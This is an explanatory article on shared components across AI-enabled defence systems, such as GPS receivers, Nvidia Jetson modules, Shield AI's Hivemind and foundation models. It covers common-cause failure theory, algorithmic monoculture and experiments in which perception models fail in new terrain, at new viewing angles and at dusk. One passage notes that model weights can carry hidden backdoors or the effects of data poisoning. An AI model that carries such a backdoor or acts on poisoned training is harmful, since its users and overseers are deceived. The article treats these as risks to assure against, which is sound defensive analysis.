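# Common safety and security risks in AI-enabled defence systems, and whether to assure them together or one by one

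## What AI-enabled defence systems have in common

AI-enabled defence systems are weapons, vehicles, sensors and command networks that depend on artificial intelligence (AI) for part of their work, such as finding a tank in aerial imagery, steering a drone around an obstacle or suggesting a target to a commander. Armed forces usually buy and approve them one programme at a time, but many contain the same parts, including satellite navigation receivers, small computers, autonomy software and AI models. A weakness in one of these parts can therefore affect a drone, a patrol boat and a command post at once. Authorities that approve such systems can either set common requirements and reuse test evidence across all of them, or examine and regulate each system separately.

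A platform is a vehicle, weapon, sensor or command system that a force fields as a unit. A component is a model, program, chip, sensor or dataset that engineers can build into several platforms.

The US Department of Defense, also titled the Department of War since 2025, reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. A use case is a specific scenario in which the department employs AI, so the figure doesn't show how many of the 378 depend on the same component. KJZZ, in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), describes ten of the projects, whose tasks include identifying targets on the battlefield, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. *Is US Defense Acquisition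 Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) puts the department's dedicated portfolio for autonomy and AI at $13.4 billion for fiscal year 2026. The department also wants to bring its scattered drone efforts under a single headquarters, which is to reach initial operating capability by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

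### AI, machine learning and autonomy

These three terms overlap, and writers often treat them as one thing. AI is the broadest. GAO reports that the department defines it as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, learning from experience, drawing conclusions or taking action. Learning is only one of these examples, so software that doesn't learn can also count as AI, such as an expert system, which applies rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Shield AI (2024), a Californian maker of autonomy software, described a method for coordinating several uncrewed aircraft in air defence. The method combines expert systems with reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward.

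In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following written rules. Honeywell Aerospace used it in 2026 to build a model that detects and tracks targets. Terrill (2026), in *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*, reports that Honeywell's engineers spent three months training and deploying the model. On October 8, a scout aircraft used the model to identify and follow a target, then passed the information to a second aircraft, which flew to the target by itself and delivered a payload. Learned models are harder to assure than ordinary software because their behaviour varies with the input and the surroundings, so nobody can test them exhaustively. Lugo and Davis point out that a model's performance can also degrade when the environment or the mission no longer matches the training data. This mismatch, called distribution shift, can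 occur even if the code hasn't changed.

A system is autonomous in a function if it can carry out that function without human input once someone has activated it. It does not need machine learning to do this. A traditional military autopilot, for example, uses fixed rules to hold course and height along a route that people planned before take-off. In its advertising, Shield AI (2026) contrasts such autopilots with its own software, which can reroute in flight. Systems that use machine learning but have little autonomy are just as common. Maven, which the department set up in 2017 as its flagship AI project, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, and commands use the results to direct human analysts to unusual activity. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends a military decision but does not itself use force.

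### The layers of a modern system

*AI and International Security*, a taxonomy of risks by Puscas for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, notes that armed forces put AI into both static systems, such as planning software, and moving ones, such as uncrewed vehicles. Most systems draw on some part of the same stack, though planning software needs no flight controls and a cheap drone may carry no language model.

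The bottom layer consists of sensors: cameras, radar and satellite navigation receivers. GPS equipment is a well-documented shared component. GAO reported in 2022 that the department planned to put modernised GPS equipment, which can use a newer military signal called M-code, into about 700 weapon systems. The hardware comes as standard cards. In 2021 GAO described one card that the Air Force had almost finished developing, to be tested on both the Marine Corps' Joint Light Tactical Vehicle and the Army's Stryker, and a second, badly delayed card for aircraft and ships. GAO reported that by 2024 the department was dealing with possible shortages of GPS chips and cards, while vehicles, munitions and handheld devices all relied on receivers. Russian drones also share a commercial part. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign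 Parts* lists navigation modules from the Swiss firm u-blox in the Lancet-3, the Orlan-10 and the Shahed-136.

Sensor data goes to a computing board. At least four Russian weapons reportedly use Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers that can run AI models on the vehicle itself. The institute says a Jetson module handles the Lancet-3's image processing. Tom's Hardware, in *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, relays Ukrainian reports that the Shahed MS001 and the V2U attack drone use one model, the Jetson Orin. Ukrainian military intelligence says it recovered a Jetson module from the wreckage of an S-71M cruise missile, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*. Most of these identifications come from Ukraine, a party to the war, though it published a photograph and chip markings for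 the missile.

Flight or vehicle control software keeps the machine stable and turns a command such as "climb and turn left" into movements of the control surfaces and engine. *Navy Demonstrates AI Autonomy on BQM-177A Target* (Naval Aviation News, 2025) describes one example, Advanced Vehicle Control Laws, which the manufacturer Kratos integrated into a US Navy target drone. Such software depends heavily on the airframe, so the US Air Force has standardised the connection to it rather than the software itself. Its government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), prescribes how the software that flies the mission connects to the software that keeps the aircraft safe. *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (U.S. Air Force) reports flight tests of the standard on General Atomics' YFQ-42 and Anduril's YFQ-44,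 two prototype drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters.

Autonomy software chooses routes, divides tasks among several vehicles and reacts to the unexpected, as a pilot or helmsman otherwise would. Shield AI's Hivemind and Collins Aerospace's Sidekick compete for this role in the Air Force's drone programme, and Anduril has developed a rival called Lattice. A Collins spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*) that Sidekick had flown on "three or four" platforms during its classified development.

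Perception models convert images or radar returns into labelled objects. Some, such as Honeywell's, are used on a single maker's vehicles. Several military commands use Maven, so an error in how it labels one type of vehicle could affect all of them.

A foundation model is a large model, such as the language models behind chatbots, that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. Few companies can afford to train one, so separate military users easily end up with the same supplier. US forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude as well as Maven in the Iran campaign. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, whose Air Force unit is working out how to operate the new drones, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he would like to ask a language model after a flight why the autonomy software acted as it did, a capability that is still in development.

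Training data is harder to trace than a chip, which has a part number that can be read from wreckage. Developers often adapt a public dataset or a model that someone else has trained. Lugo and Davis warn that the weights of such a model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can carry a hidden backdoor into a fielded system. The weights can also carry the effects of data poisoning, the corruption of training data to change what a model does. The remedy they describe is an AI bill of materials, an inventory of a model's datasets and training settings.

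The last common element is the tools engineers use to simulate, test and update all this software. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a pipeline it developed with Shield AI that notifies a vehicle when a new version is ready, then delivers it from a central store in a container with everything it needs to run. The Air Force wants something similar for its whole uncrewed fleet. *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, Open Arsenal's official page on the standard, lists simultaneous updates across the fleet among the benefits, but a faulty update would also reach every aircraft at once.

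Civilian systems use the same layers. In 2023 GAO counted about 1,200 current and planned AI uses at 20 US civilian agencies, including analysing camera and radar data at the border, which is close to what a military surveillance system does. *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*, published by TechRadar, reports that hobby and commercial drones widely use the Jetson Orin to recognise images, and mentions speculation that Russia's Molniya drone carries one. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the modules are consumer-grade products for students, developers and start-ups, and that it does not design them for military purposes. The maker of a component may therefore never have tested it in the conditions a weapon meets.

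### One autonomy package on many platforms

Hivemind is an unusually clear example of a component moving between platforms, although most public information about it comes from Shield AI, the company that sells it. The company's *Hivemind Enterprise* describes four parts: EdgeOS, which runs on the vehicle; Pilot, a catalogue of ready-made behaviours such as mapping, object tracking and motion planning; Forge, which is for design and testing; and Commander, which links the vehicles to a command system. Shield AI counted six types of aircraft with Hivemind in August 2024. *Beyond the Airframe* (Bradley, 2026), by a former F-16 pilot who works for the company, put the total at more than 20 platforms in March 2026. By July the company was claiming tests on more than 30 types of aircraft, vessel and ground vehicle, according to *Shield AI's Hivemind software demonstrated in uncrewed maritime mission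 with Thunder Tiger* (Military Embedded Systems, 2026). These figures count integrations and tests, so they do not show how many weapons in service use Hivemind.

Hivemind has run on very different aircraft and boats. It has flown an F-16, the MQ-20 Avenger drone and a variant of the UH-72 Lakota helicopter. In February 2026 it flew Anduril's YFQ-44A jet, and the operators switched the aircraft to Lattice mid-flight. The department then chose Hivemind for LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone that is to operate in swarms under a single operator, according to Shield AI (2026). Shield AI (2026) also announced that the Air Force gave it a production contract in June for the software, separate from the aircraft. At sea, two SeaShark boats from the Taiwanese firm Thunder Tiger used Hivemind in July to search an area, identify a ship and escort it away. Two boats from another maker, Kraken, carried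 out nearly the same exercise in Portsmouth in September, according to a company release in Seapower Magazine, *Shield AI and Kraken Technology Group demonstrate Hivemind-enabled autonomous maritime teaming* (2026).

Hivemind's decision-making core and the tools for building and testing it stay the same from host to host. On Honeywell's aircraft, the core supplied route planning, mission management and communication between aircraft; on Kraken's boats, it coordinated the search and replanned the mission after the escort. Everything that ties the core to a particular vehicle changes. The YFQ-44A keeps its own flight software underneath, and Honeywell brought its own detection model. According to Defence Industries, in *Shield AI Demonstrates Hivemind on BQM-177A, Supporting Navy Manned-Unmanned Teaming Goals*, the BQM-177A needed an onboard computer, communications equipment, an operator interface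 and software updates from Kratos. The SeaShark boats needed links to maritime radar and to the identification signals that ships broadcast, neither of which Hivemind had used before.

Shield AI reports that reuse saves a great deal of time. It says that more than three years passed between signing the contract and flying the F-16, compared with less than 180 days for the Kratos Firejet. Honeywell reached autonomous flight after six weeks, against an estimate of 54. These figures measure the time to a first flight, and proving that a system behaves well takes longer. Shield AI concedes in *From Concept to Combat* (2024) that even extensive and costly flight testing often fails to prove how autonomy will perform across the full range of relevant environments.

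The U.S. Air Force presents the split between mission software and flight software as a safeguard. *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* states that the split lets programmes update the mission software "without impacting airworthiness". If the interface works as intended, the split protects against crashes. But an aircraft can fly normally while its mission software follows the wrong ship, so approving the flight software is only part of establishing that the whole system is safe.

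### Safety and security

In Puscas's taxonomy, safety failures are unintended and come from inherent limits in how developers build AI systems and how those systems work, while security failures come from deliberate attempts to disrupt how a system learns or acts. A further group of risks comes from people misusing or over-trusting AI, and includes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

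Accidental failures and deliberate attacks often involve the same underlying weakness. For example, a vehicle-recognition model trained on very few examples of vehicles in snow may mislabel a truck on a winter patrol, which is a safety failure. If an enemy learns which patterns confuse the model and paints them on his own trucks, the same weakness becomes a security problem. An input altered on purpose to make a model err is called an adversarial example. Training data may also have gaps, either because it was curated carelessly or because an attacker poisoned it.

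Satellite navigation can also fail through natural causes or deliberate interference, since a receiver can lose its signal among mountains or because of a jammer. Defence Blog reports in *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* that the V2U drone carries a single GPS module and probably navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. It links this reduced reliance on GPS to Ukrainian jamming. Such a drone depends less on a radio signal and more on a vision model and its stored map, which can fail in other ways.

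Testers can use trials to estimate how often a confusing input will turn up in ordinary use. But an attacker will look for such an input and use it repeatedly, so a low failure rate in trials is little evidence that the system will withstand an attack. If several platforms carry the same model, an input that works against one may work against them all. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one underlying fault or event makes several systems fail. Multiplying the systems' separate failure rates together can badly understate how likely this is.

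### Shared assurance and system-by-system regulation

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has the safety, security and other properties claimed for it. Developers often present the evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use. A safety case is an assurance case for a claim about safety. The stated use matters because a test supports a claim only for conditions reasonably like those of the test. A system's operating context is the place, task, enemy, users and conditions for which an authority has tested or approved it.

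Under shared assurance, authorities set common requirements and tests for many systems, and programmes reuse the resulting evidence. Once a navigation receiver or a language model has passed an agreed set of tests, the next platform's developers can cite the results and concentrate on what is new. An authority can also accept test results or approval from another organisation or country, a practice that officials call reciprocity. Shield AI and Honeywell similarly want customers to reach deployment "without having to rebuild confidence in each new system every time", according to a statement that Terrill quotes.

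System-by-system regulation applies rules and approvals to each weapon or platform separately. The authority examines the whole system, including its sensors, software, weapons and crew, in the context where a force intends to use it. An aircraft needs its own airworthiness approval, and a new weapon needs its own legal review. Even if a component has passed on one platform, the authority examines it again as part of the next. States can also regulate this way by treaty, by prohibiting or restricting a defined class of weapon.

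Existing institutions combine the two approaches. According to GAO, the US defence department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues department-wide guidance on the responsible use of AI, and the military services and defence agencies implement it in their own programmes.

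## Theory: why a shared component makes separate systems fail together

Reliability engineers developed the theory of common-cause failure for equipment duplicated for safety, such as cooling pumps and flight-control programs. If two pumps each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, both fail together only one time in a hundred. By that arithmetic, a designer could reach any level of reliability by adding more unreliable pumps. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, calls such results "little more than mathematical curiosities", because the failures of real components are rarely, and probably never, fully independent.

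### Two systems

Suppose that two systems each fail with probability p. The correlation between their failures, written ρ, is 0 if the failure of one tells us nothing about the other, and 1 if they always fail together. The probability that both fail is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the product for independent systems. The second is the covariance, the extra probability that both fail because their failures tend to coincide. With p = 0.1, the systems fail together 1% of the time if they are independent. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5 percentage points, for a total of 5.5%. At a correlation of 1 the total is 10%, the same as for a single system, so the second system provides no backup.

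Correlation matters even more when failures are rare. If each system fails once in a thousand uses, two independent systems fail together once in a million. A correlation of 0.1 between their failures raises that to about once in 10,000, a hundredfold increase.

Industry often uses a simpler measure called the β-factor, the probability that, when one of several duplicated units fails, a common cause has disabled the others too. Littlewood cites a 1981 hardware study that claimed data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. Its example is a system that works as long as two of its three units work, and that must fail less than once in a thousand demands. Each unit could fail 18 times in a thousand if the units were independent, but only about five times with realistic common causes. Littlewood also questions whether the β-factor stays constant as engineers improve the units. They may remove the faults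 peculiar to one unit and leave the common ones, in which case better units would improve the whole system only a little.

### A fleet of ten platforms

In a hypothetical example, ten types of platform each have a 5% chance per year of developing a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, five or more types will develop one in the same year about once in 16,000 years on average (a probability of about 0.00006 per year). If every flaw comes from one component that all ten types share, all ten will develop it together once in 20 years on average (a probability of 0.05 per year). The expected number of affected types is 0.5 per year in both cases.

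The table also includes a mixed case, where the shared component has a 1% chance of a flaw and the rest of each platform has a slightly over 4% chance, so the total for each type is still 5%.

| | All flaws independent | About a fifth of the risk shared | All flaws from one shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of affected types per year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one type is affected | 40% | 34% | 5% |
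| Chance that five or more types are affected | 0.006% | 1% | 5% |

Sharing a component therefore makes extreme outcomes more likely without changing the average number of flawed types. Even the small amount of sharing in the mixed case makes a flaw in five or more types over 150 times as likely as it would be with independent flaws. A force whose platforms all depend on one component would find no serious flaw in 95% of years, compared with 60% for a force with independent flaws. It could easily mistake a long run of such years for proof of safety.

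### Why separately written programs fail together

Two programs can fail together even if they share no code. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why in a NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagined a large population of programmers who could all write a program to the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of them whose program would give a wrong answer. It is high for inputs that nearly everyone finds hard and near zero for easy ones.

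If two teams from this population work without contact, their programs fail independently on any given input x, so both fail on it with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs met in use, the probability that both fail is p² + Var(θ), where p is the average failure probability of one program and Var(θ), the variance of θ(x), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. This is the formula for two systems with Var(θ) in place of ρp(1 − p). Across all inputs, the failures are independent only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

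Suppose that a fifth of the images reaching a vehicle-recognition model show vehicles in snow. Half of the models that developers might build mislabel any given snowy image, and every model labels the other images correctly. Each model then errs on 10% of images. Two models from separate companies both err on a quarter of the snowy images, which is 5% of all images. If their errors were independent, they would both err on 1% of all images.

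This effect limits how much extra versions can improve reliability. Eckhardt and Lee calculated the reliability of a system that runs several versions of a program and takes a majority vote. The average version failed on two inputs in 10,000, and the target was less than one system failure in a billion. If versions failed independently, five would be enough, but once the calculation allowed for some inputs being harder than others, it took seventeen. Nobody had measured how difficulty was distributed, so they had to assume a distribution, and the figure of seventeen is only an illustration. If more than half of the programmers fail on some input, adding versions makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

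They also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe all this. The formula for two systems is exact, but the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often five platforms out of ten fail together. An engineer estimating that needs to know which conditions are hard and how many systems fail in each.

Hughes reached a similar result for hardware in 1987. In his model, operating environments correspond to software inputs, and some are more stressful than others. Littlewood explains that if one of two identical pumps has failed, the environment is probably harsh, so the other pump is more likely to fail too. The effect has also appeared in real programs. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, many of the 27 versions contained common faults.

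### Deliberately different methods

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing techniques. Each method has its own difficulty function, because an input that is hard for one may be easy for the other. The probability that both programs fail is the product of their average failure probabilities plus the covariance of the two functions. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two programs built by different methods may fail together even less often than independent ones.

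Suppose that a second model in the snow example uses a thermal camera. It has no trouble with snow, but it mislabels half of a different fifth of the images, those taken on hot afternoons when engines hardly stand out from the ground. Each model still errs on 10% of images, but they never err on the same one. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, think negative covariance, as in this example, is unlikely in practice. They write that the dependence Eckhardt and Lee described is nevertheless the worst that can happen when the methods differ. The benefit depends on whether different images are difficult for each method. Buying from two suppliers achieves little if both train similar networks on similar images.

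Testing separate programs with the same test cases can make them more alike. Popov and Littlewood compared testing two separately developed versions of a program with independently chosen sets of test cases and testing both with one shared set. If a shared set misses a fault, the fault remains in every version that has it. Two versions developed in the same way therefore fail together more often, on average, after shared testing than after the same amount of separate testing. For versions built by deliberately different methods, shared testing can make joint failures more or less frequent. Shared instructions can have a similar effect. If a customer answers one team's question wrongly and sends the answer to every team, all the versions may acquire the same error. An authority that gives many programmes identical requirements and tests can therefore create a common cause of failure, even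 if their components differ.

Shared tests are sometimes better than separate ones. Popov and Littlewood find that if test cases are expensive to write and cheap to run, testers should merge the two sets and run every case on both versions. This makes the versions more alike, but it also removes more faults from each, so the pair becomes more reliable. If running the tests is the main expense, each version should get its own set.

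### Monoculture

Computer scientists call dependence on one program a monoculture, after the practice of planting a field with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Geer writes in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* that Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word for computing, in 1997. It became much better known through *CyberInsecurity* (2003), a report on Microsoft's dominance by Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues for the Computer and Communications Industry Association. They argued that Microsoft's near-monopoly itself increased the security risk, whatever the quality of its products. A passage quoted in *The Cost of Principle* (2003) warns that as long as society depends on one operating system from one vendor, an attacker could disrupt critical infrastructure "in a single blow". According to EDRi, a European digital-rights organisation, Geer and his colleagues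 called on governments to intervene and to treat competition policy as part of security policy.

Their argument applies especially to attacks. In the fleet example, the chance of a flaw is 5% whether or not the platforms share the component. But an attacker has more reason to search for a flaw that exposes ten types of platform than for one that exposes a single type. Sharing a component can therefore make attackers more likely to find and use a flaw, as well as increasing the number of systems the flaw affects.

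Developers can add diversity without giving up a common product by making its copies differ. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft decided to scramble code in Windows Vista to make it more resistant to viruses and worms. Scrambling varies the arrangement of the code between machines, so an attack that depends on the exact arrangement may work on one machine and fail on another. It does not fix errors in the program's logic, which every copy shares. Geer felt vindicated by the decision but insisted that the underlying risk had not changed.

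*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a monoculture can do harm even if nothing unusual happens. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

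If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it would often get that evaluator's first choice. Under many models of human and algorithmic error, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, either ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The second firm therefore benefits from using a separate ranking. It also benefits if its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, when both of these conditions hold, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does. At that level, the two firms would still hire better people overall if both kept their own evaluators.

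The loss can be small. In one of their examples, with three candidates, the firms' total benefit falls by about 4%. Under one standard model of ranking, sharing has no effect, and an algorithm that is far more accurate than the evaluators leaves everyone better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there, though the question is open for other models.

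The hiring model fits defence only where units choose from a common pool, for example if two commands use the same software to decide which suspected missile sites to search first. It doesn't fit a drone that mistakes a lorry for a tank, because the drone isn't competing with other units for the lorry. The incentives in the model apply more widely. Each programme office has good reason to buy the most accurate component on the market, and no office bears all the harm that results if they all buy the same one.

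### The case for sharing

The fleet example assumes that a shared component is as likely to have a flaw as each of ten separate ones. Supporters of sharing dispute this because a force can spend ten testing budgets on one component and observe it on ten platforms at once.

More hours of use without failure give stronger evidence that a component is reliable. If a component has run for n hours without failing, in conditions typical of its future use, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3/n times per hour. If ten separate components have each run for 1,000 hours without failing, the tester can therefore put the limit for each at about three failures per 1,000 hours. The limit is ten times lower for one shared component that has run for 10,000 hours without failing.

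Some software in long use has been very reliable. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, cite measurements of control and monitoring systems whose potentially safety-related functions failed about four times in 100 million hours. They caution that measuring reliability after years of service is different from assuring it before deployment.

Sharing a component also makes faults easier to repair. Removing one fault usually corrects the program's behaviour on many inputs, and every platform that uses the component can receive the correction. If ten teams have made the same mistake in their own code, each has to find it separately. But a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and colleagues point out that engineers who predict reliability from a record of steady improvement are assuming that the latest fix did not make the program worse.

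The weak point of this case is the phrase "conditions typical of its future use". Littlewood and colleagues knew of no way to test a program in one environment and use these statistical methods to predict how reliable it would be in another. Ten thousand hours over desert are weak evidence of how a navigation model will perform over a snow-covered forest. Pooled hours from an aircraft, a boat and a ground vehicle are most useful for functions that receive the same inputs on all three, such as decoding a satellite signal, and least useful for functions that depend on the surroundings.

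### How much diversity one dataset can provide

Military developers who want several different models may have only one suitable set of training data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether such a developer can still train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same input.

Whether separately trained models fail together depends on the source of their errors. Training usually involves random choices, such as a network's starting weights. If a model errs on an input because of an unlucky choice, the developer can train it again with new random choices, and some of the new models will probably be right. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a certain class of stable training methods, the chance that all the models fail on such an input falls exponentially with the number of models. These methods need a great deal of data, and Cohen and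 colleagues find that training each model on a separate portion of the data is usually more practical.

If the error comes from a gap in the data, retraining or adding models on the same data doesn't help. Suppose one type of vehicle accounts for one image in a thousand, and a developer collects 1,000 images at random. There is a 37% chance that the type is missing, in which case every model trained on those images may fail to recognise it. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 images, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, whatever the training method, the amount of data must grow with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable probability that all the models fail.

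Splitting the training data in half leaves each model with fewer examples to learn from. Yet two somewhat weaker models trained on separate halves can have a lower joint failure rate than one stronger model trained on all the data and used twice. The proof assumes that the models can represent the correct rule exactly. If neither can, both may fail on the same inputs for that reason.

Adapting one pretrained model, such as a foundation model, for several systems adds another common cause of failure. Cohen and colleagues show that if pretrained models differ in how often they lead to an error on some input, systems adapted from the same one fail together more often than systems adapted from separate ones. Suppose that half of the available pretrained models lead to an error on a certain image 20% of the time, and the other half never do. Two systems built on separately chosen models both fail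 on that image 1% of the time, but if they share a model, both fail 2% of the time. The difference is a variance, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Further adaptation generally can't remove a blind spot the shared model already has.

It can be hard to tell from test results whether models fail together because they share something or because some questions are hard for any model. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the answers of 72 language models and found that much of their apparent excess agreement disappeared once the analysis allowed for hard questions. But the analysis counted a question as hard when many of the models got it wrong, so a flaw common to all of them would look like difficulty. The distinction matters more to the engineer who has to prevent another joint failure than to the commander dealing with the current one, because replacing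 a shared component helps only if the replacement can handle the inputs on which the original failed.

### When each side wins

The formulas show how much more reliable a shared component must be than the separate components it replaces. Suppose that two systems back each other up, and each would fail 10% of the time with its own component. If a shared component replaces these and causes all the failures, both systems fail whenever it does. With a correlation of 0.5 between failures of the separate components, sharing reduces the chance that both systems fail as long as the shared component fails less than 5.5% of the time. If the separate components failed independently, the shared one would have to fail less than 1% of the time. The case for sharing is therefore strongest where the separate components would have been very similar anyway.

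For the fleet of ten, whether a shared component is better depends on what the force wants to avoid. If it wants as few flaws as possible on average, the shared component is better if its yearly chance of a flaw is below 5%. If the force mainly fears losing half of its platform types at once, that chance has to fall to about 0.006%, an 800-fold improvement. Pooling the test hours of ten platforms makes the evidence only ten times stronger, which is far from enough to demonstrate such an improvement. And if evaluators overlook a flaw in the shared component, all ten types inherit it.

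The value of sharing a component also depends on whether failures are accidental or caused by an enemy. Accidental faults often show up on one platform first, which gives engineers time to correct the others, so sharing works well when repairs are quick. An enemy who finds a flaw can keep it secret and use it against every platform on the same day. Diversity is then worth more, if the platforms can stand in for one another and the alternative component doesn't fail under the same attack. For example, a patrol boat with a different navigation system is a useful backup for a drone only if it can do the drone's job and the two systems don't rely on the same satellite signal.

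## Experiments on models, sensors and chips used across platforms

Platforms that share a component fail together when the same conditions make that component fail on each of them. Experimenters look for such conditions by changing one thing at a time, such as the terrain in an image or a few documents in a training set, and recording the effect on the output. Most test a model on a computer and never install it on two vehicles. Applying their results to a fleet therefore assumes that the same model makes the same errors wherever it receives similar inputs.

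### New terrain, weather and sensors

A perception model learns whatever separates the classes in its training images, including the surroundings. If every lorry in the training set stands on bare ground, the model may rely on a clean outline, which trees and buildings break up. This reliance is stored in the model's weights, so every platform that runs the model has it.

*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) describes an experiment with synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed image from the echoes an aircraft collects along its path. A drone carried the radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain. The researchers trained ten models to identify the type of vehicle, then tested them with one condition changed. The table gives the share of vehicles that SARATR-X, a foundation model for radar images, identified correctly, and the best result among the ten models.

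| Change between training and test images | SARATR-X | Best of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 96.4% (SARATR-X) |
| Different radar frequency band | 89.2% | 89.2% (SARATR-X) |
| Different polarisation (orientation of the radio waves) | 84.6% | 84.6% (SARATR-X) |
| Steeper view from above | 39.9% | 43.1% (ConvNeXt) |
| Different sides of the vehicle | 26.4% | 29.0% (ViT) |
| Open ground to city, factory and woodland | 19.5% | 33.6% (HDANet) |

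SARATR-X lost little accuracy on a new frequency band but failed in new terrain. In woodland it identified 2.7% of vehicles correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among 40 types. The harder tests also used smaller training sets, which lowers accuracy by itself, but this explains little of the fall, since the version that failed in new terrain had still trained on about 20,000 images, compared with about 28,000 for the version that coped with a new band.

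The viewing angle matters most for a component that moves between platforms. When SARATR-X was trained only on images of vehicles taken from 15 degrees above the horizontal, its accuracy was 58% at 30 degrees, 41% at 45 degrees and 21% at 60 degrees. The angle differs this much between an aircraft that looks sideways at distant vehicles and a drone that flies almost over them, even on the same day, in the same place and with the same radar.

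The models' ranking also changed. ViT came last of the ten in the ordinary test but first when the radar saw new sides of the vehicles. A buyer who chose the winner of the ordinary test would have ended up with a poor model for woodland. A single agreed test can therefore lead every programme to choose the same unsuitable model, unless it includes the conditions that each platform will meet.

Combat would probably be harder than any of these tests. The drone mostly flew at night in light wind and without rain, over vehicles that stood well apart. The data also exclude the hardest cases, because the researchers could not label some vehicles that were largely hidden by trees or buildings. Such cases would be much more common with an army that hides its vehicles on purpose.

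Developers of military models often lack real radar images of the vehicles they want to recognise, so they train on simulated ones. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, funded by the French defence ministry, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of simulator matters. They put the same 3D models of ten vehicles, most of them military, into two simulators and trained the same algorithm on the output of each. On real radar images, the models trained with one simulator identified 81% of the vehicles and those trained with the other 86%. Everything else was equal, so the difference came from the simulators' simplifying assumptions.

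Training on both sets of images raised accuracy to 88%, less than two percentage points above the better simulator alone. This small gain fits the theory of diverse methods, because the two simulators use much of the same physics and probably share many errors. If several programmes use one simulator, its simplifications become a common cause of error in otherwise unrelated models.

Results on simulated data can also overstate accuracy. An earlier team had reached almost 95% accuracy on a public dataset whose simulated vehicles closely matched the real ones, but Camus and colleagues report that accuracy dropped to 66% in a slightly less favourable test. In war, nobody can match a simulation to the particular tank that an enemy has fitted with extra armour and an anti-drone cage.

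Darkness can make several different models fail at once. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors that search drone images for missing people. They added nine effects to daylight pictures, including smoke, rain, dust and low light, each at three strengths. They set each detector's confidence threshold on clear images and did not change it afterwards, as an operator would on a real mission. Their main measure was recall, the share of the people present that the detector finds.

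In rain, the detectors lost at most 11% of their recall on one of the two sets of images. When the light fell to about 4.5% of its original level, equivalent to dim dusk, recall fell to zero for all three detectors on both sets. Results were nearly the same on real photographs, with two of 759 people detected in 300 drone images taken at night. An operator would have had no warning, because a picture in which the detector misses everyone looks the same as one with no people in it.

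A force that had bought the three detectors from three different suppliers would have gained nothing at dusk from their different architectures, because all three relied on an ordinary camera and on training images taken in good light. In the terms of Eckhardt and Lee's model, dusk was an input that every developer found hard.

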